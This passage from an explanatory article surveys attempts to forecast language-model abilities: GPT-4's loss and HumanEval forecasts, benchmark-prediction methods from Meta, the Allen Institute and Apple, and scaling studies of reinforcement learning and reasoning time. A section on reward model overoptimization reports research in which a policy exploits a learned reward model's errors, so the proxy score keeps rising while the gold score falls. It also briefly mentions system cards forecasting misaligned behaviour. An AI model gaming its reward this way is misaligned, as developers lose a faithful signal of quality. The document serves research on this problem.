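The score is hard to forecast because you also have to forecast the probability of every wrong option. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 percent, but also raises that of one wrong option from 1 to 5 percent. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it predicts the right answer better. The Brier score had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 paper, but it did not restore the lost predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that separate scaling laws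 for the wrong answers might help.

On HumanEval, any program that passes the tests counts as correct, while MMLU questions list wrong options alongside the right one. OpenAI could also estimate small pass rates on HumanEval by having a model attempt each problem many times. Its success in predicting HumanEval results therefore doesn't show that it could predict scores on exams like MMLU, for which it published no forecast.

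### The plan to register predictions

OpenAI wrote that accurately predicting future abilities was important for safety. It planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI could satisfy this plan by recording its predictions internally, without publishing them. But in the launch post, it also promised to scale up work on methods that would give society better guidance about future systems, which would be hard to do if the predictions stayed private.

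GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the obvious next test because it scaled up pretraining further and was OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, contains no loss curve, scaling fit or advance prediction. Its only figure on scale is an improvement of "more than 10x" over GPT-4's computational efficiency. OpenAI ran automated safety evaluations throughout training, which can detect an ability when it appears but don't forecast it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for the card. The card notes that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety when a model is tested only after it has been fully trained.

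OpenAI apparently kept making forecasts without publishing them. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company projects a new model's expected performance from all the models trained before it. Chen said that GPT-4.5 had matched the projection and called it proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm". The article gives neither the forecast nor a measure of how close it came, so it is much weaker public evidence than the GPT-4 charts.

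By 2026, OpenAI's system cards covered many more kinds of evaluation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) by simulating deployment with traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses abilities in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the card also covers OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Simulated deployment and the index help assess a model that already exists, but neither forecasts, before training, what a larger model will be able to do.

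In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these measurements for METR. The post that released them, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, also makes a prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki tells readers to expect "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. This public prediction is tied to a number, which is more than OpenAI had offered for GPT-4.5, but it names no particular ability, so almost any impressive result at that loss would seem to confirm it.

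Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's loss scale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The HumanEval forecast comes closest to a counterexample, but it predicted pass rates from compute without using the loss.

The 2023 methods also could not have predicted gains from a new kind of training, because both GPT-4 forecasts extrapolated from the compute used to train smaller models in the same way as GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models.

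### One benchmark among dozens

The loss forecast is a strong test of link 1 (more scale gives lower loss), although it covers only one large run on one kind of text. OpenAI extrapolated a curve over at least three orders of magnitude of compute, probably four, and the model's loss matched it.

The evidence for link 2 (lower loss gives better benchmark scores) is one selected part of one coding benchmark, HumanEval. OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0 percent. GPT-3.5 had scored 48.1 percent by itself and 65.8 percent with an added technique called CodeT. Adding this technique therefore gave nearly all of the gain without a larger model, and a forecast based on compute alone would not have included CodeT's effect.

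The same report gives GPT-4's results on dozens of exams, none with a forecast. The gains over GPT-3.5 were very uneven:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
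| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom tenth. Post-training probably doesn't explain gains like this, since the base model did as well on average as the post-trained model on the multiple-choice questions. That supports a connection between pretraining and exam scores, but you could not have predicted from the loss curve that law would improve so much and essay writing not at all. The HumanEval forecast was narrow even as a test of programming, since GPT-4 could write two-thirds of HumanEval's short functions but solved only 3 of 45 hard LeetCode problems.

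OpenAI did not test link 3 (better scores mean ability at real work) with a forecast either. Its closest test asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without knowing which model had written which. The test used 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, and people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 percent of them. In the launch post, OpenAI also reported "great impact" from using GPT-4 in its own support, sales, content moderation and programming, but gave no measurements.

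## Meta's and Apple's attempts to predict benchmark scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on part of one coding benchmark, but none of its exam scores. In July 2024, Meta published a forecast of a score on a multiple-choice exam, using a predicted loss as an intermediate step. In December 2025, Apple published a method that predicts the score directly from compute. Researchers elsewhere have tried similar forecasts on many more benchmarks, with mixed results.

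### Meta's two-step forecast

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's report on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a way to forecast its benchmark scores in two steps:

1. Meta trained small models, using at most 10^22 FLOP for each, and measured their loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. It then fitted a linear relation between this loss and training compute.
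2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss on the correct answers to accuracy. The curve is flat where models are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. This fit also used Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had more training compute than the small ones.

To forecast the large model's accuracy, you put its compute into the first relation to get a loss, then read the accuracy for that loss off the curve. The second step is link 2 of the chain (lower loss gives better benchmark scores) written as a formula, although the loss here is measured only on the answers to test questions, not on text in general.

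Meta showed its forecast for ARC Challenge, the school science test. It called the forecast "quite accurate" and said that it only slightly underestimated the model's final score, but gave no figure for the error. Meta described this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, and the large model did use about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. But only the first step had to extrapolate that far, because the S-shaped curve was also fitted to Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the large model's compute.

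The Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer, so one curve working for both families is a little surprising and counts in the method's favour. But ARC Challenge was an easy test, because the large model's score was probably close to the top of the curve, where errors in the predicted loss have little effect on the predicted score.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and accuracy follows this curve:

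accuracy = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 0.8)))

Suppose a forecaster always predicts a loss that is 0.05 too high:

| Part of the curve | Actual loss | Predicted loss | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near guessing | 1.30 | 1.35 | 25.5% | 25.3% | 0.2 |
| Steep middle | 0.80 | 0.85 | 62.5% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| Near the top | 0.30 | 0.35 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.3 |

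In the middle of the score range, an error of about 6 percent in the loss causes a 9-point error in the score, while near the top an error of 17 percent in the loss has almost no effect.

After post-training, the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 83.4, 94.8 and 96.9 percent on ARC Challenge. Anyone who expected the largest model to beat the middle one could have been wrong by at most about five points. Meta's forecast was for the base model, whose score may have been somewhat different. Meta wrote that the method can predict the score before pretraining begins, which doesn't mean that it recorded a prediction then.

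Meta also used small models to predict how a large model would perform with different mixtures of training data. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested that model on several benchmarks, so it didn't rely on the predictions alone.

### A test on eight benchmarks

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar two-step method to eight benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models and data. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They used these to predict the scores of two larger models with the same training data, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute,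 respectively, as the largest model on the ladder. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two larger models.

| Benchmark | Predicted, 7 billion | Actual, 7 billion | Error in points | Error in points, 13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
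| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The predictions were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The largest error was on ARC Challenge, where Meta had reported success. These models scored in the low sixties, where the curve is steep.

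The published errors can be separated into errors in the predicted loss and errors in the curve that converts loss to accuracy. For the smaller target model, Bhagia and colleagues predicted a loss on ARC Challenge that was 7 percent too high. Given the true loss, their curve would have predicted about 57 percent accuracy, still almost 5 points too low. The error in the loss lowered the prediction by nearly 6 more points. The two errors can also cancel. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the loss was off by 11 percent and the curve by 4 percent, but the final prediction was off by only 2 percent.

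BoolQ isn't in the table because the team left it out of the main results, along with Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Performance on these two didn't improve steadily across the ladder models. A fairer count might therefore be four successes in ten benchmarks.

Some of the failures were foreseeable. The team measured how much the loss on each benchmark fluctuated near the end of training in the largest ladder model. When it fluctuated more, the error in predicting the target model's accuracy from its true loss tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.82 for the smaller target). Scores are also noisier on benchmarks with fewer questions. MMLU and HellaSwag each have more than 10,000 questions, while OpenBookQA has 500, so chance alone can move its score by about 2 points.

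The MMLU result applies to only one of two ways to give a model a multiple-choice test. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each option. In the other format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. According to the team, models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so every model on the ladder would have scored at about chance, with no trend to extend.

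The team also replaced the loss on correct answers with the loss on ordinary web text. Web-text loss is closer to what scaling laws predict, so this is the more direct test of link 2. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the relative error in predicted accuracy fell from 5.9 to 3.0 percent for the smaller target model and from 6.1 to 5.4 percent for the larger one. For the smaller model, the error on ARC Challenge fell from 16.9 to 1.4 percent, but the errors on HellaSwag and Social IQa more than tripled.

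Bhagia and colleagues kept the original version because it did better on MMLU, which they cared about most. The choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing how each version did on the target models. Someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would have to choose without that information.

### Apple's direct formula

Errors in the first step carry over into the second, so a method with a single step might do better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple. They fitted accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

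−log(Q) = A / C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used nearly the same formula, but averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Apple took the logarithm of the average, so the calculation still works even if a model never solves a particular problem. For multiple-choice tests, Apple first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing would score zero.

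The study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Three quarters of the text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. For the main test, the team used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, it did the same with a more flexible curve that has six adjustable constants and can bend once.

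| Benchmark | Type of answer | Average error in points, Apple's formula | Average error in points, flexible curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science) | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | Multiple choice | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | Multiple choice | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Multiple choice | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 3.0 | 1.7 |
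| LBPP (programming) | Program | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | Short answer | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Program | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | One word | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Short answer | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Worked solution | 5.6 | 8.1 |

Apple's formula was off by 2.0 points on average and the flexible curve by 2.5. These are good results, but each method did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them on a new benchmark. Errors in points can also look small when scores are low. On LBPP, an error of 1.5 points was 13 percent of the score, because the models solved only about a ninth of the problems.

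In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found that the two-step method with an S-shaped curve was off by 4.7 points on average, while their own formula was off by 1.5. The Allen Institute's team had also tried merging its two steps into one formula, which did worse than the two-step version on half of its benchmarks. The team fit that formula's seven adjustable constants to only 16 models, while Apple fit two constants to many more runs. Apple's advantage may therefore come from having fewer constants rather than from skipping the step of predicting loss. Apple also extrapolated over a much shorter range.

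Apple's formula doesn't include the loss, so its predictive success can't show that the loss is what matters. In a separate check, the team fitted S-shaped curves relating several measures, including the loss, to benchmark accuracy. Each measure accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy, which supports link 2 for models trained on the same data.

Krajewski and colleagues list several limits:

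- The fit depends on the training data. When they trained models only on C4, a public collection of web pages, performance on code and mathematics was no better than chance.
- Each task has a minimum amount of compute below which extrapolation is unreliable.
- They tested one training recipe, and no models with post-training.
- They report average errors but no range of uncertainty around a prediction.

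Apple's researchers also used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the formula can't predict when a model will start to succeed at a task that smaller models fail. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast had the same limitation. Apple's largest runs used only about a thousandth of the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so the study provides little evidence about whether the formula works for frontier models.

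The untested designs include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Universal scaling law* (2026) has since fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy of such models on HellaSwag, ARC and several other benchmarks. Apple released all its losses and scores, so other researchers can check its fits or try different formulas, which they could not do with GPT-4.

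### The probability of wrong answers

The loss on the correct answer does not measure the probability of each wrong option, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that these probabilities also affect a multiple-choice score. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 picks it if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but not if one of them gets 0.6.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such differences don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of the two was competing with the right answer, so these changes don't behave like random errors around an average.

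They also found that larger models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, which makes sense if larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

The Allen Institute's team tried a simple version of Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal to predict the wrong answers too, using a loss that covered all the answer options. For the team's smaller target model, this reduced the prediction error on four benchmarks and increased it on the other four. On MMLU, the relative error rose from 1.3 percent to 18.3 percent, which is an error of about 9 points in the predicted score.

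Schaeffer and colleagues measured individual questions and did not try to forecast total scores. The ladder forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag were accurate even though they left out the wrong answers. So the problem is real, but it seems less serious for total scores on large benchmarks than for single questions, at least when all the models share the same data and design.

### Tasks that follow a clean trend

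Researchers who publish a forecasting method tend to choose benchmarks on which it has a chance of working. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study. Once they had transformed the loss in a standard way, performance followed a straight line for 18 tasks, or 39 percent.

On the other 28 tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or improved suddenly along an S-shaped curve. A straight line doesn't fit that last group, but Meta's method could, because it uses an S-shaped curve. Meta's method may therefore work on more than 39 percent of the tasks, provided that some of the small models have already left the flat part of the curve.

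The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. When they measure it on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another public collection, lie on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measure it on computer code, the models trained on C4 do better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice between these two texts changes which training collection looks better.

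Small differences in the test also matter. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. One version of the testing software had an incorrect answer key for Social IQa.

Lourie and colleagues caution that all their data came from two earlier projects, and that better techniques may make these trends more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) attributes part of this unreliability to poor tuning, which already distorts scaling laws for loss and causes more trouble when a forecast depends on several stages of training and many tests. The paper also notes that when models are pretrained on the same data, equal loss goes with equal capabilities even if their designs or tokenizers differ.

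*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a small example of this regularity. Its models had 14 to 600 million parameters, and some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to performance.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions the use of average loss to predict benchmark scores. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the average loss assumes that this one number is enough to predict every task, but two models can have the same average loss while being good at different things. The paper instead proposes training a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities of individual tokens.

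### Which scores researchers can predict

Link 2 is well supported for large multiple-choice benchmarks when the training data stays the same and the small models already beat guessing. In those conditions, the Allen Institute's forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag were within about 2 points at up to 200 times the compute. But the same method failed badly on ARC Challenge, so forecasts aren't reliable for every such benchmark even under these conditions.

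The evidence is weaker for tasks in which a model writes its own answer. Apple's formula was off by an average of 2.6 points on its six benchmarks of this kind, compared with 1.5 on its six multiple-choice benchmarks, and it extrapolated by less than a factor of seven. The largest error was on GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right in a row. None of these methods gives a usable forecast for tasks on which every small model still scores no better than chance, so they can't predict when an emergent ability will appear.

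These forecasts are also for models before post-training, while companies usually advertise scores measured after it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by grouping models with similar pretraining compute, regardless of how developers post-trained them, and estimating the scores attainable at each compute level. These estimates are useful for planning, but they don't predict what a particular model will score.

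Even a small change to the data late in pretraining can affect benchmark scores. Meta found that adding GSM8K's training problems near the end raised its 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 24 percent but made almost no difference to its 405-billion-parameter model's. A curve fitted to small models trained this way would have started too high and risen too slowly, and a forecaster would have needed to know about the added problems to see why.

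## Scaling studies of reinforcement learning and reasoning time

A scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't account for anything a developer does after pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities if one gets more reinforcement learning, which changes its parameters, or more reasoning time, which doesn't. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining laws treat the later use of a model as given, while post-training laws treat the starting model as given.

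In a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. If four attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones are 0.5 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

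### OpenAI's o1 charts

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a US contest for strong high-school mathematics students. Accuracy rises smoothly with training compute on one chart and with test-time compute on the other.

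Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that this makes an exponential rise in compute look like steady progress. If accuracy rose by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, going from 50 to 80 percent would take a thousand times as much compute. The line would eventually have to flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

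OpenAI gave no usable compute values on either axis, so outsiders can't estimate how much compute the next 10 points would take. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that the training axis covers only reinforcement learning, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining. OpenAI had reported predicting GPT-4's loss, but it didn't say it had predicted any of these results.

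The scores depended heavily on how OpenAI used the model:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 12% |
| o1, single attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Taking the most common of 64 answers added 9 points on AIME but less than 1 point on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. The term "test-time compute" therefore covers several procedures, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies unless researchers specify which procedure they used.

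### Meta's curve with a ceiling

A year later, a team working mainly at Meta published far more detail about reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate, R:

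R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is compute in GPU-hours, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the longest run, the fit gave A = 64.5 percent, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, which imply the following progress:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
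| --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The team fitted these constants to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate stayed close to the curve, and a new fit to the whole run put the ceiling at 65.5 percent. Ceilings from three repeats of a shorter run varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so the early fit was as accurate as the variation between runs allows.

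But this was an easy test, because the team extended the curve by only a factor of two and the model had already made nearly all of its gain. The second half of the run could add at most about 3 points. The forecast for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was a somewhat harder test. The team extended that curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the results again stayed close to the curve.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same part of the longest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74 percent, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 64.5 percent.

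Some choices raised the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer (in an early recipe) | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |

Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling substantially in the early recipe. Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale the rewards, and which problems to stop repeating once the model had mastered them. The paper is inconsistent about the method for running training and answer generation in parallel. Its abstract lists this method among the choices that mainly affect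 speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that change the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within about 2 points of each other. Even undoing the arithmetic fix, which had added 9 points in the early recipe, made almost no difference. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, so you can't add up the gains from separate experiments.

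Short experiments can also favour the wrong method. With longer answers, the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain, but it ended with a higher pass rate. Other recipes became unstable before their performance levelled off. One based on DeepSeek's method did so after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers exceeded the length limit. The curve describes training that stays stable, much as pretraining laws describe well-tuned models.

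### Results beyond the training problems

The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also tested the models on AIME, and in the main runs those scores rose along with the pass rate on the held-back problems. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-back pass rate kept rising. The team did not fully study how well the gains carry over to other problems and left that to future work.

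Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The team also fitted S-shaped curves and straight lines to part of a training run and used them to predict the rest. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the training data and the kind of task.

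Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason or makes them use existing ones more often. One test counts the problems that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. A problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time will almost certainly count. If the model stops using the method that worked after training, its single-attempt score barely changes, but the problem no longer counts as solved.

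Cheng and colleagues most often found that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score and lowered the 1,024-attempt score, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, which Qwen had rarely solved, both rose: from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. About an eighth of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. (With only 16 answers to compare, some of those approaches may just have been rare.)

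If reinforcement learning mostly reweights methods a model already has, its ceiling depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The higher ceiling Meta found for Scout fits that idea. But the S-shaped curve applies to one fixed model, so researchers can't use it to predict how much a better base model would raise the ceiling.

### Company results from 2026

Meta gave much less detail when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Charts in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) show the pass rate on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of training steps, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts. Meta took this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Accuracy also rose on tasks not seen in training. But the charts give compute only in steps, and the compute used per step depends on the batch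 size and the length of the answers. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, Meta gave no fitted ceiling and no forecast made partway through the run.

The Chinese company Xiaomi was more open about its training. It released its training records, tasks and software, so other researchers can study how the scores changed during the run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with 1,568 samples and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step. Xiaomi also used a wider range of tasks and put more compute into grading the answers.

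Google DeepMind researchers made the longest extrapolation, though with small game-playing networks rather than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and tested the curves at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest fitted runs.

The games' own scores extrapolated badly, so the team had every pair of trained players attempt the same levels, counted the one with the higher score on each level as the winner, and converted the wins into Elo ratings like those in chess. At ten times the compute, the predicted ratings were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, the error was about 11 points, and the forecasts were too high in both games. An Elo rating only compares players with each other,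 so it doesn't measure how much of the game a player can complete.

In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the larger network did worse at 3 × 10^14 because the players were switching from fighting enemies to finding the dungeon. In their view, the players could reuse the capacity that had gone into fighting, so a larger network didn't help, and the smaller one got more practice for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every reinforcement-learning problem.

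### Optimising a learned reward too far

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is good. For tasks like summarization, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

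*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, measured how this damage grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

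The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks its favourite, the gold score follows this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log(n) − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are fitted constants. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

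| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the formula has log(d) in place of the last d, and the gold score again rises before it falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula in the table using results for up to 1,000 answers before testing it with up to 60,000. Few of the studies of reinforcement learning or reasoning time make such an advance prediction.

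Larger reward models and more preference data improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

The experiment shows that the reward can keep rising while quality falls, but the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, so the peak may be elsewhere with real human judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also used a gold model, this one with 70 billion parameters, and found a law that links the damage to the amount of preference data.

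OpenAI got its best AIME result for o1 by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers. The extra selection helped, and OpenAI could tell because AIME problems have known answers. Without known answers, a developer would need some other check on quality to notice that more selection had started making the answers worse.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising with reasoning time, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning time increases. The group included Anthropic staff and researchers in the company's Fellows programme. They gave models very easy questions with distracting details. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had.

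With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered almost every question that contained distractions. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent, and to about 80 percent when the distractions were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent on questions with five distracting statements. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and its accuracy on questions with code distractions improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

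The Claude figures are better evidence than the DeepSeek figures that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Claude's drop in accuracy appeared when the researchers told the model how much to reason. DeepSeek's large drop appeared only when they collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. A model that is already confused may write more, so confusion could explain both the longer answers and the mistakes.

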